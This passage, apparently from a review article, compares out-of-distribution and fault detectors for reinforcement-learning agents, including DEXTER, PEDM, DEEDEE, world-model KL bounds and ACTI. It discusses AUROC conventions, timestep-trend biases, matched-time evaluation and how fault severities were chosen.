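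The other tests add the noise to familiar tasks. Observation noise, a sensory shift, corrupts what the agent sees after the environment has updated its state. State noise, a dynamics shift, alters the state before the environment computes the next one. For each noise level, Nasvytis and colleagues trained an agent under uncorrelated noise until its reward settled, then compared that reward with an agent's reward without noise. Light noise reduces the reward by about 1%, medium noise by about 25% and strong noise by about 50%. Observation noise on CartPole, Acrobot and Reacher (a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target) gives 18 settings, and state noise on CartPole and Reacher gives 12. The researchers left out state noise on Acrobot because it tended to raise the agent's reward, which made the three levels meaningless.

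DEXTER suits this test well because the 794 features it computes from each reading's ten-step window include correlations between each value and earlier ones, along with medians, numbers of peaks and frequency content. It fits a separate isolation forest for each reading and averages the forests' scores, so it can't detect a fault that only changes how two readings move together. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across readings.

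The other detectors compared were PEDM and two changepoint detectors from statistics, which monitor a data stream for a lasting change in its distribution. OCD, from Chen, Wang and Samworth, runs likelihood-ratio tests for a change in the mean of each reading at several scales and combines the results. Chan's detector looks for a change that affects only some of the readings. The early comparisons lacked simple statistical baselines like these two. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three noise levels.

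| Noise | Environment | Correlation | DEXTER | PEDM | OCD | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | CartPole | 1-step | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Observation | CartPole | 2-step | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Observation | Acrobot | 1-step | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Observation | Acrobot | 2-step | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Observation | Reacher | 1-step | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
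| Observation | Reacher | 2-step | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| State | CartPole | 1-step | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| State | CartPole | 2-step | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| State | Reacher | 1-step | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| State | Reacher | 2-step | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

DEXTER had the best score in 17 of the 18 observation-noise settings and 11 of the 12 state-noise settings. PEDM averaged 0.59 on observation noise and 0.57 on state noise. But some of DEXTER's wins were over detectors that performed at about chance level. On Reacher with 1-step correlated state noise, DEXTER itself scored between 0.51 and 0.56, which is too low to be useful.

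On observation noise in CartPole and Acrobot, the changepoint detector OCD averaged 0.73 and PEDM 0.55, a larger gap than Nasvytis and colleagues suggest when they call the changepoint detectors only marginally better in those environments. On Reacher, both changepoint detectors were at chance and usually raised an alarm in the first few timesteps. That makes sense because they assume a stable average before the change, and a moving arm's readings don't have one. The researchers also set the detectors' expected time between false alarms to one episode length. If false alarms come at random, about 63% of clean episodes would contain at least one, whereas DEXTER+C's target is 1%. A fairer trial would run a changepoint detector on the errors of a dynamics model, which should average about zero on clean data, but this study did not test this.

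For all these AUROCs, Nasvytis and colleagues use an unusual convention and report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a fall in a detector's scores after the onset counts as much as a rise. No entry can be below 0.5, and a detector with random scores will average slightly above it. In real use, a detector would have to raise an alarm for both rises and falls in its scores to detect the same shifts.

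### Why one-step errors miss correlation

PEDM scores one transition at a time, and each transition contains two noise values, one in the current reading and one in the next. These values are independent under uncorrelated noise and also under 2-step correlation, where consecutive timesteps belong to different sequences. The noise within a single transition therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so a one-step detector can't detect the correlation unless it drives the agent into unusual states. PEDM's scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50 across the three levels of Reacher's observation noise fit this explanation well.

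Under 1-step correlation, consecutive noise values become related, but the effect on the error depends on how the model makes its forecast. In the test where the reading is pure noise, the best forecast is the average, since uncorrelated noise is unpredictable. The error is then the next noise value, which is as large as before. At the other extreme, a model might carry the current reading forward, so that its error is the difference between two consecutive noise values. With a weight of 0.95, the typical size of that difference falls from 1.4 times the size of the noise to 0.3 times, so the fault would make the agent look more normal than usual.

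Adding up the errors over time doesn't help either. PEDM+C, which applies DEXTER's cumulative sum to PEDM's scores, never raised an alarm on the pure-noise test. After the onset, the model tends to err in the same direction several times in a row, which would be easy to detect from signed errors. But PEDM's score is a squared distance, which discards the direction, and the average size of the errors doesn't change.

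PEDM's average of 0.84 on Reacher's observation noise with 1-step correlation is harder to explain. Falling errors would produce that score under the researchers' convention, but PEDM+C also raised an alarm after about 20 timesteps in those settings, and its sum grows only when errors exceed their clean average. So the errors probably rose, and the arithmetic above doesn't explain why.

A one-step model can hide correlated noise by learning to predict it. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, added 1-step correlated noise to recordings from trained agents in six environments. A random forest predicted each observation from the previous observation and action, and a linear regression then checked whether older observations explained any of the remaining error. The resulting score should rise with the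 correlation, but it rose in only 7 of 16 combinations of environment and training algorithm, mostly locomotion tasks with many readings, and fell in 8. In environments with few readings, the forest had learned the noise pattern and left nothing for the regression to detect. Mysore fitted the forest to the noisy recordings, whereas PEDM trains on clean ones, so the mechanism isn't quite the same. But a detector whose training data already contain correlated noise could well have the same problem.

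### Older dynamics shifts and the alarm problem

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran DEXTER and PEDM on five dynamics shifts introduced by Haider and colleagues: scaled actions, noisy actions, actions with a constant offset, changed body mass and an external force. Each shift had a minor and a severe version in both CartPole and Reacher. DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of the ten minor settings, and PEDM had the higher AUROC in nine of the ten severe ones. PEDM's average AUROC rose from 0.65 on minor shifts to 0.93 on severe ones, while DEXTER's fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

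It is odd for a detector to do worse on a larger fault. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER's need for a longer window. Their explanation is plausible for CartPole, where a severe fault can drop the pole before ten faulty timesteps have passed, but less convincing for Reacher, where a failing arm doesn't end the episode.

DEXTER's minor scores also vary surprisingly little, all lying between 0.71 and 0.76 across ten combinations of fault and environment. Faults with so little in common would normally differ in how hard they are to detect, so some of the score may come from something they share. One candidate is timing, because the shifted timesteps always come later in the episode than the clean ones they are compared with.

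PEDM's lead on severe faults extended to alarm speed on CartPole but not on Reacher. On CartPole, PEDM+C raised its alarm within one to three timesteps of a severe fault, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. On Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 on both the severe action offset and the severe external force, but PEDM+C took an average of 192 and 200.8 timesteps to raise an alarm. Missed episodes count as the full episode length, about 200 timesteps, so these alarms almost never went off. DEXTER+C took 66 and 55 timesteps on the same two faults, despite AUROCs below 0.70.

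A high AUROC and a silent alarm are compatible because a cumulative sum depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose that 199 of every 200 clean timesteps score 1 and the other scores 1,001, which makes the clean average 6. If every shifted timestep scores 5, the AUROC is 0.995. But each shifted timestep is below the clean average, so the cumulative sum never gets going. Rare large prediction errors on clean data could have done something similar on Reacher. They would also raise the alarm threshold, which Nasvytis and colleagues took from the highest sums reached in clean episodes. A dynamics model can therefore separate a fault almost perfectly and still be useless with the wrong alarm rule. (Mittag and colleagues later reran both detectors on other shifts, and their results favor PEDM on some and DEXTER on others.)

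### Two statistics instead of 794

If DEXTER works because it looks at a window, it may not need so many features. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the ten-step window and the isolation forests but reduced the features to two per reading. One is the average over the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

$$k_t = s \exp\left(-\frac{d_t}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

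where $d_t$ is the sum of the nine squared differences, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings that control the scale.

Aljaafari and colleagues found it surprising that these features detect correlated noise, since neither is explicitly about time, and they left the reason open. A short calculation partly explains why. If a reading consists only of uncorrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, positive and negative values largely cancel, and the window average has a standard deviation of 0.32. With 1-step correlation at a weight of 0.95, neighboring values have similar errors that don't cancel, and the average's standard deviation rises to 0.92. The expected value of $d_t$ drops from 18 to about 4, because the latest value now resembles the others. With 2-step correlation, the average's standard deviation is 0.68 and the expected $d_t$ is about 11, so both features still change, but by less.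 On a real task, the agent's own movement makes these effects harder to see.

DEEDEE trains much faster than the other detectors. On 45 episodes of Pusher, it took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM, 6 for Chan's detector, 15 for OCD and 20 for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues claim a roughly 600-fold reduction in computing, which is about right against DEXTER, but the saving in training time against PEDM is closer to 110-fold.

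The DEEDEE paper's claims about accuracy match its tables less well. On observation noise, it states that DEEDEE beat PEDM and both changepoint detectors in all 12 settings, but DEEDEE beat PEDM in only 11. The exception was Reacher with strong 1-step noise, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. The paper also reports seven wins over DEXTER, but the table has six wins, a tie and five losses. DEEDEE's average lead of 5 percentage points over DEXTER is correct, though nearly all of it comes from Reacher with 2-step noise, where DEXTER had been weak. The claims about state noise are correct. DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 settings and DEXTER in 10, with an average lead over DEXTER of about 9 points.

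DEEDEE has no clear advantage on the older dynamics shifts. PEDM had the best score in four of the five severe settings on Reacher, with 0.95 to 0.99 where DEEDEE had 0.65 to 0.72. Over all 20 settings on Pusher and Reacher, DEXTER averaged 0.79, and DEEDEE and PEDM both averaged 0.76. The similarity of the scores across faults is also more striking here than in the DEXTER study. In seven of ten pairs, DEEDEE had exactly the same AUROC for the minor and the severe version of a fault, which makes it doubtful that the fault explains the score.

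Two details of the setup probably flatter DEEDEE a little. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on a separate set of 100 episodes. If those episodes contained faults, DEEDEE had information that the other detectors lacked. And most of the rivals' scores are identical to the ones in the DEXTER study, so the comparison adds little independent evidence about DEXTER or PEDM. Still, two cheap statistics matched or beat 794 on most of the correlated-noise settings, which makes it doubtful that DEXTER's success there depends on its elaborate features. (Using only one of the two usually lowered the score.)

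### Autoencoders with a conformal threshold

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant and colleagues also learned the dynamics, but they used five conditional variational autoencoders trained on clean transitions. Each one compresses the next state into a short random code and then reconstructs it, with the current state as additional input. The reconstruction error is the score, because common transitions should be reconstructed accurately and rare ones badly. Unlike PEDM's models, the autoencoders receive the next state as input. They don't receive the action, which the frozen policy largely determines from the current state.

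The tests used LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum and CartPole. For each environment, the researchers ran 1,000 clean episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions and 500 with physical parameters drawn from wide ranges. In CartPole, for instance, gravity was 10 in training but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50 in these episodes, and the pole could be up to ten times its normal length. The competing detectors were PEDM, DEXTER, a DropConnect detector and a dropout version of UBOOD. UBOOD's designers had found that its bootstrap versions outperformed the dropout one, so this comparison used a weaker version of the method. The table gives AUROC.

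| Environment | Shift | Autoencoders | PEDM | DEXTER | DropConnect | UBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Parameters | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Ant | Parameters | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum | Parameters | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| CartPole | Parameters | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| LunarLander | Actions | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | – | – |
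| Ant | Actions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Pendulum | Actions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 | – | – |
| CartPole | Actions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 | – | – |

The autoencoders came first in only three of these eight rows. DEXTER beat them on disturbed actions in three of four environments, and PEDM was ahead by 0.004 on Pendulum's parameters. The autoencoders have the best average over the two shifts in every environment because they were never far behind on either. Prashant and colleagues report that the autoencoders have a relative lead of 8% or more on CartPole, but that is the lead over PEDM, and the lead over DEXTER is about 6%.

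The same rows compare the two older detectors, PEDM and DEXTER. In all four environments, PEDM did better on changed parameters and DEXTER did better on disturbed actions. Nasvytis and colleagues had found that DEXTER was better on minor action noise and PEDM on severe action noise. The two studies agree if the disturbances here were mild, but that is only a guess without matched severities.

Another test measured how well detectors recognize rarely visited states, such as very high speeds, in unaltered environments. The autoencoders and UBOOD scored about the same, though the autoencoders led by 0.002 to 0.06 in three environments. The study's "overall" score includes this test for the autoencoders but not for PEDM or DEXTER, so it isn't a fair way to rank the autoencoders against those two.

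The guarantee needs more caution than the scores. Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking a new score among scores from a calibration set, which here are reconstruction errors on clean transitions. Prashant and colleagues place the threshold a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the sorted errors and state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$, assuming that the calibration set is large and representative of training. But clean calibration data can only fix how often *clean* transitions exceed the threshold. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is lower than 95% of clean errors, so a single autoencoder flags about 95% of ordinary transitions. It will also flag at least 95% of shifted transitions, provided that it reconstructs them no better than clean ones. The guarantee depends on that extra assumption, and a detector that raised an alarm at random on 95% of timesteps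 would also detect 95% of shifted transitions.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. They reduce these by raising an alarm only when all five autoencoders exceed the threshold, but this also lowers the detection rate. If each autoencoder flags 95% of shifted transitions, all five might flag as few as 75%. Correlation between timesteps also weakens the guarantee, since standard conformal arguments need calibration and test scores to be exchangeable. The reported AUROCs don't measure these effects because they involve no fixed threshold.

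### World models on image tasks

Some agents already contain a learned transition model. DreamerV2 is one example: it learns a world model, which predicts future observations in compressed form, and trains its policy inside that model. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used this model as a detector. At each timestep it has a memory $h_t$ of the past and a new image $x_t$, and it estimates a code $z_t$ for the current situation. The detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

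$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big].$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $h_0$ is an empty memory. The left side is the surprise, or how much the new image changes an estimate based on memory alone. The right side measures how much the image helps a model with no memory. Familiar images cause little surprise and are informative, but a strange image tends to be more surprising and less informative. This breaks the inequality, which has no threshold to tune.

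Zollicoffer and colleagues compared this "KL bound" with RIQN and with PP-Mare, which measures the pixel difference between the image predicted from memory and the image rebuilt after the model receives the real one. The comparison used the same policy for all three and covered 41 changes across Atari games, simulated robots and a small grid world. By AUROC, the KL bound came first or tied for first on 32 changes, RIQN won on 7 and PP-Mare on 2. All of RIQN's wins were on the simulated robots. The table averages the results by type of change, counting scores printed as at least 0.99 as 0.99.

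| Change | Settings | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| High noise | 4 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Perturbation | 8 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Damping or friction | 8 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

RIQN was best on low noise in all four robot tasks but close to chance on most changes in damping and friction. Similarly, on the earlier benchmarks it did much better on sensor faults than on dynamics shifts. All three scores compare a forecast with the actual outcome, so the differences here are within the prediction-error family.

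RIQN also had many false alarms. Its false-positive rate on clean runs was between 17% and 43% on Atari, 52% in the grid world and 68% on one of the robot tasks. The KL bound's rate was 1% or less everywhere. Zollicoffer and colleagues had tuned RIQN's alarm settings for each environment. But RIQN was built for at most a few dozen sensor readings, and these tasks use images, so the comparison is better evidence about RIQN on images than about RIQN in general. The AUROCs are computed from only the left side of the inequality. They show that surprise is a good score, while the evidence for the bound as an alarm rule comes from the false-positive rates and delays.

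The grid world also exposed a weakness that any model trained on the agent's own experience is likely to share. An agent that always walked through a door from left to right had never seen the back of it. When the researchers disabled the goal, the KL bound often flagged the unfamiliar view of the door instead, and its accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.21 for RIQN. After the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the room, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

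## Comparisons against a clean run at the same timestep

Many AUROCs in the earlier comparisons were computed within single episodes, counting timesteps before the onset as clean and those after it as shifted. Danesh and Fern (2021), Nasvytis et al. (2024) and Aljaafari et al. (2025) all used this design. The shifted timesteps always come last, so a score that rises over an ordinary episode will separate late timesteps from early ones whether or not there is a shift.

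### Scores that rise without a fault

A "detector" that ignores the agent and outputs only the number of the current timestep can get a perfect AUROC. If the shift begins at step 166, every shifted timestep has a higher number than every clean one, so the AUROC is 1. Starting the shift at a random point in each episode doesn't solve the problem. This detector still scores 1 within any one episode. If the comparison pools timesteps from many episodes, it scores 5/6, or about 0.83, because late timesteps are shifted more often than early ones.

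Much the same thing happened when Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, compared detectors meant to predict when a simulated robot that follows written instructions will fail. Of 500 episodes, 51 failed. A successful episode stops once the robot has finished, while a failed one runs on, so the failures averaged 28 rounds of planning and the successes 13. The number of rounds alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. When they used only the first five rounds of every episode, the four real detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

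*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) describes the same problem outside robotics, as a "run-to-failure bias" in datasets from Yahoo and NASA. Many real machines run until they break, so anomalies cluster near the end of the recordings, and a rule that just labels the last point as an anomaly has a very good chance of being right.

OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, measured the size of this effect on LunarLander. One of its eight detectors borrows the Lyapunov exponent from chaos theory, which describes how fast two nearby trajectories move apart. The detector takes a short window of states, finds the most similar window in the clean data, and follows both for another $H$ steps. If $d_0$ is the distance between the two at the start and $d_h$ the distance $h$ steps later, the score is the average logarithmic growth:

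$$z_t = \frac{\log(d_1/d_0) + \dots + \log(d_H/d_0)}{H}.$$

The Lyapunov detector's score should rise when a fault makes the motion less stable. With before-and-after labels, its AUROC averaged 0.901 over the nine shifts. But the AUROC was still 0.812 on clean episodes in which every step from 166 onward was labeled as shifted. Those episodes contained no fault, so everything above 0.5 came from the score's own trend. Comparing scores under real faults with clean scores from the same timesteps gave an AUROC of 0.539, barely better than chance.

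Most of the other detectors showed the same trend more weakly. PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, window statistics and CUSUM all scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the falsely labeled clean episodes. A lander falls in its early steps and later brakes and settles on its legs, so detector scores are likely to change during an episode.

The density estimate had the opposite trend, with an AUROC of 0.376, because it rated late timesteps as more normal than early ones. Before-and-after labels would therefore make it look worse than it is. Nasvytis and colleagues reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, a convention that would turn 0.376 into 0.624, so a trend in either direction can be mistaken for detection.

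### Comparing late timesteps with late timesteps

A matched-time comparison needs two runs with the same seed, one with the shift and one without. It takes the scores from the onset $t^*$ onward in both runs and discards everything earlier:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(z^{\text{shifted}}_t > z^{\text{clean}}_u\big), \qquad t, u \ge t^*,$$

where $t$ and $u$ are random timesteps after the onset.

Suppose a clean run of six timesteps has the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a shift starts at the fourth timestep. If the shift has no effect on the score, the shifted run also ends in 4, 5 and 6. Before-and-after labels compare these with 1, 2 and 3 and give an AUROC of 1. The matched comparison uses the clean run's 4, 5 and 6 instead and correctly gives 0.5. If the shift adds 1.5 to each score, the last three become 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. They exceed the clean scores in eight of nine pairs, for an AUROC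 of 0.89.

That last figure is slightly too low in one sense, because each shifted score was higher than the clean score from the same timestep. The formula pools all timesteps after the onset, so it also compares the shifted run's fourth timestep with the clean run's sixth. A trend that continues after the onset can therefore still hide some of the real effect, although it can no longer make a detector appear to detect a shift when it doesn't.

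As a diagnostic, OOD-RL-Bench also reports a simpler correction that subtracts the false-label score. For PEDM, this gives roughly $0.935 - 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.76$, compared with 0.874 from the matched comparison. Subtraction overcorrects here because AUROC cannot exceed 1. A detector that would separate most faulty timesteps without the trend gains little from it, but subtraction removes the trend's full contribution to the false-label score.

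Two runs at the same timestep can be at different stages of the task. If a sticking engine delays the landing, the clean craft may already be standing on the pad at step 300 while the faulty one is still in the air. A score that only distinguishes flying from standing would then appear to detect the fault. The benchmark's designers deliberately accept this because the delayed landing is a real consequence of the fault. However, a good matched score for a live fault may reflect where the agent ended up, with little sensitivity to the fault itself. This problem doesn't arise for shifts edited into recordings, because both runs are the same flight.

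A deployed agent has no clean run of the same episode to compare with. The closest practical equivalent is an alarm threshold that changes over the episode. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for robot policies, sets the threshold at each timestep to the average score of successful runs at that timestep plus a margin. It chooses the margins with functional conformal prediction, a statistical method, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs should ever trigger an alarm. Limiting false alarms per run is stricter than letting 5% of clean timesteps exceed the threshold.

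### Nine shifts on one lander

With matched-time scoring, PEDM had the highest average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench (0.874), followed by window statistics (0.839), the density estimate (0.730) and ensemble disagreement (0.720). An autoencoder, which tries to reconstruct each state from a compressed version, scored 0.705, ahead of Mahalanobis distance (0.649), the Lyapunov detector (0.539) and CUSUM (0.495).

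The best detector depended heavily on the shift, as the table shows. In the benchmark, a "regime switch" displaces the whole distribution of readings, and a "broken correlation" shuffles readings across time.

| Shift | Best detector | Matched AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Readings set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.000 |
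| Broken correlation | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Regime switch | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| Stuck actuator | Density estimate | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Constant scaling of state changes | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 |
| Gradually increasing scaling | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 |

Simple baselines won on the first four shifts, which are nearly solved. PEDM won on the three changes to the transition rule and on delayed observations. A delayed reading is an ordinary state, so detectors that look only at states can't identify it, but a dynamics model can detect that the reading doesn't follow from the previous state and action. PEDM's two weakest wins are of little practical use, because it would have to flag about 85% of clean timesteps to catch 95% of shifted ones.

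A density estimate was best at detecting a broken actuator in this test, even though it doesn't use the action as input. The faulty engine pushes the lander into positions and speeds that were rare in the clean data, and the density estimate detects those. PEDM doesn't receive the executed action, so it has to infer the fault from prediction errors.

The average ranking also depends on the choice of shifts. Density ranked first on two shifts but finished well behind overall because it did poorly on the others. The gap between PEDM and window statistics is only 0.035, and a tenth shift could have closed it. The two were nearly equal on false positives, with averages of 0.378 and 0.384.

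Severity matters just as much. In a separate sweep over the constant scaling, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 when every change in state was 15% larger than normal to 0.927 when it was 120% larger. The table uses the 0.927 result, so the main comparison used a very large fault, at least for this shift. All the results come from one trained policy, with 20 episodes per shift, and the designers present them to demonstrate the benchmark more than to judge the detectors.

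### Fixing severities before running the detectors

The ranking of two detectors can reverse as a fault gets larger, as it did for DEXTER and PEDM on the older dynamics shifts. A researcher who chose the severities after seeing such scores could have made either detector score higher than the other.

In their November 2026 follow-up, Mittag and colleagues fixed the severities before they ran any detector. For each shift in each environment, they ran a pilot policy from 20 starting points at a range of severities and measured how much the data changed. For most faults, the measure was something like the typical distance between shifted and clean states. For a stuck actuator, it could be the difference between commanded and executed actions. They fitted a curve that could only rise with severity, then picked five severities whose effects were about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect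 the shift could produce in that environment.

These levels rank shifts by severity more than they measure how large the shifts are, and the ten policies in the actual test may react differently from the pilot. But the procedure prevents anyone from choosing the severity at which a favorite detector looks best.

Of the 54 combinations of nine shifts and six environments, 39 passed this screening. Delayed observations failed in four environments because a longer delay sometimes changed the data less. This is probably because these agents move in cycles, so readings delayed by about one full stride resemble the current ones. Scaling the state changes made the simulator numerically unstable in three environments at high severities. Scaling tied to certain actions failed in four because those actions were too rare or too common, or because the effect had too few distinct levels.

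Only four shifts passed everywhere: sensor noise, readings set to zero, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require at least six, but lowered the minimum to four after seeing this outcome and before running any detector. The main ranking uses only these four, which limits it in two ways. The first three only edit recorded observations, so the policy never reacts to them, and the best LunarLander detector had already reached 0.997 or more on each. In addition, ten of the fifteen excluded combinations were dynamics shifts, the kind on which dynamics models had the clearest advantage in the benchmark. On the three simulated walking robots, the stuck actuator was the only dynamics shift left.

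### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The follow-up tested the benchmark's eight detectors, DEXTER, DEXTER+C and a single dynamics model that scores plain prediction error. The other four were new. Mittag and colleagues were mainly interested in one of these, called ACTI (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility). It uses two learned models. One predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the other works backward and predicts the current state from the next one. ACTI compares how probable the transition was in each direction:

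$$c_t = \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

It then measures how far $c_t$ lies, in either direction, from its usual value at that timestep in clean runs, and averages this distance over the last 20 timesteps. The other new detectors were a version without actions, a detector based on which states the agent visits, and a hybrid of ACTI and the state-visit detector. The study didn't test exploration-bonus scores or embedding distances computed from the policy's features, so its results don't show how either family compares.

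For every environment, the researchers trained ten policies from different seeds, kept all of them regardless of how well they performed, and refitted every detector for each one. They treated each policy as one observation in the statistics. Thousands of timesteps from the same policy share its habits and the same fitted detectors, so counting them as separate observations would make the results look far more certain than they are. (A pilot with one policy and before-and-after labels had overstated one of the gains about tenfold.)

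They also repeated the test with false labels on clean runs. Eight of the fifteen detectors separated the falsely labeled timesteps from the rest: PEDM, ACTI, CUSUM, window statistics, the Lyapunov detector and the three that score states alone (Mahalanobis distance, the density estimate and the autoencoder). It is a little surprising that ACTI did, since it already subtracts the usual value at each timestep. Perhaps its values also vary more at some stages of an episode than at others, which subtracting an average doesn't correct.

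Neither version of DEXTER separated the false labels. This counts against the idea that timing produced DEXTER's suspiciously uniform scores on the older minor faults. The result doesn't rule that idea out, because those scores came from CartPole and Reacher, which were not among the six environments here.

A stricter comparison could have removed real detection along with the trend. To check, Mittag and colleagues randomly swapped the labels of shifted and clean scores in blocks of 25 timesteps, 1,000 times, and compared the resulting AUROCs with the AUROC from the true labels. All fifteen detectors, including the Lyapunov detector, did significantly better with the true labels.

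The table gives the matched-time AUROC for seven of the detectors, averaged over the four shared shifts and five severities. The range in parentheses is the 95% interval across policies. The number after each environment is how many values the detectors receive per timestep. For Breakout, a small version of the Atari game, the values are 128 random combinations of the image's pixels.

| Environment | ACTI | PEDM | DEXTER | Window statistics | Disagreement | Mahalanobis | Density |
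|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 6 | 0.951 (0.942–0.957) | 0.904 (0.901–0.906) | 0.832 (0.826–0.838) | 0.698 (0.694–0.702) | 0.823 (0.817–0.828) | 0.645 (0.642–0.647) | 0.696 (0.689–0.702) |
| LunarLander, 8 | 0.934 (0.920–0.952) | 0.885 (0.873–0.899) | 0.907 (0.887–0.932) | 0.913 (0.898–0.934) | 0.829 (0.816–0.843) | 0.753 (0.730–0.780) | 0.816 (0.803–0.830) |
| HalfCheetah, 17 | 0.986 (0.968–0.996) | 0.969 (0.965–0.972) | 0.944 (0.936–0.952) | 0.962 (0.958–0.967) | 0.905 (0.891–0.919) | 0.890 (0.873–0.905) | 0.769 (0.723–0.815) |
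| Ant, 27 | 0.982 (0.974–0.988) | 0.961 (0.952–0.968) | 0.951 (0.944–0.958) | 0.964 (0.959–0.969) | 0.912 (0.901–0.920) | 0.916 (0.907–0.925) | 0.652 (0.630–0.676) |
| Humanoid, 45 | 0.988 (0.987–0.989) | 0.981 (0.979–0.984) | 0.958 (0.954–0.963) | 0.974 (0.971–0.977) | 0.909 (0.900–0.918) | 0.959 (0.951–0.965) | 0.666 (0.644–0.689) |
| Breakout, 128 | 0.909 (0.897–0.921) | 0.805 (0.795–0.815) | 0.838 (0.827–0.849) | 0.879 (0.875–0.882) | 0.808 (0.800–0.816) | 0.797 (0.788–0.806) | 0.693 (0.678–0.709) |
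| Average | 0.958 (0.953–0.963) | 0.917 (0.914–0.921) | 0.905 (0.900–0.910) | 0.898 (0.895–0.902) | 0.864 (0.860–0.869) | 0.827 (0.821–0.833) | 0.715 (0.705–0.725) |

ACTI scored highest of these seven detectors in every environment, and its average lead of 0.041 over PEDM is statistically significant. Most of the lead comes from mild faults. At the lowest severity, ACTI scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780, while at the highest severities the dynamics models scored within 0.01 to 0.02 of each other.

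The results call for caution because the same three researchers built the benchmark, ran both studies and designed ACTI, the winning detector. They fixed the severities in advance and kept all ten policies, which removed two of the easiest ways to favor ACTI, intentionally or not. They also reported that a version of ACTI without the backward model did about as well, which counts against their own idea. But ACTI had the advantage of averaging over 20 timesteps, while PEDM scores single transitions. No independent group has repeated the comparison yet.

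The narrow intervals make the order below ACTI look much more stable than it is. PEDM's average lead over window statistics comes entirely from Acrobot, where it led by 0.206. Averaged over the other five environments, window statistics led PEDM by 0.018, and PEDM and DEXTER were level. The intervals measure how much results vary between policies in these six environments. They don't account for the choice of environments, and dropping just one can change second place.

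The ranking of the two simplest baselines, the density estimate and Mahalanobis distance, also depends on the environment. The density estimate scored higher on LunarLander in both studies, by 0.730 to 0.649 in the benchmark and by 0.816 to 0.753 in the follow-up. It also scored higher on Acrobot. It scored lower in the four environments with 17 or more readings, usually by a wide margin, fairly clearly because the clean points there are too sparse for it. These losses left its average 0.112 below that of Mahalanobis distance.

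Mahalanobis distance can benefit from additional readings because it adds up small deviations across all of them. If the readings are independent and Gaussian, and noise raises each one's variance by 25%, the squared distance would detect the noise with an AUROC of about 0.62 with 8 readings and about 0.77 with 45. This fits the rise in its AUROC from 0.645 on Acrobot to 0.959 on Humanoid reasonably well. Additional readings would make a fault in a single sensor harder to detect, since its deviation would be diluted among 44 healthy readings.

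The single dynamics model scored 0.911, 0.006 below PEDM's ensemble, so the ensemble added very little to plain prediction error on these four shifts. Comparing the forecast with the observed next state added more. PEDM, which makes this comparison, beat ensemble disagreement in every environment except Breakout, where the two were practically equal.

### False alarms, delay and scoring time

Mittag and colleagues also measured how the detectors behave as alarms. They set each detector's threshold using clean runs, and nearly all the detectors flagged about 5% of clean timesteps. The false-positive rates in the table instead use the threshold that catches 95% of shifted timesteps. The scoring times are medians over the six environments, in microseconds.

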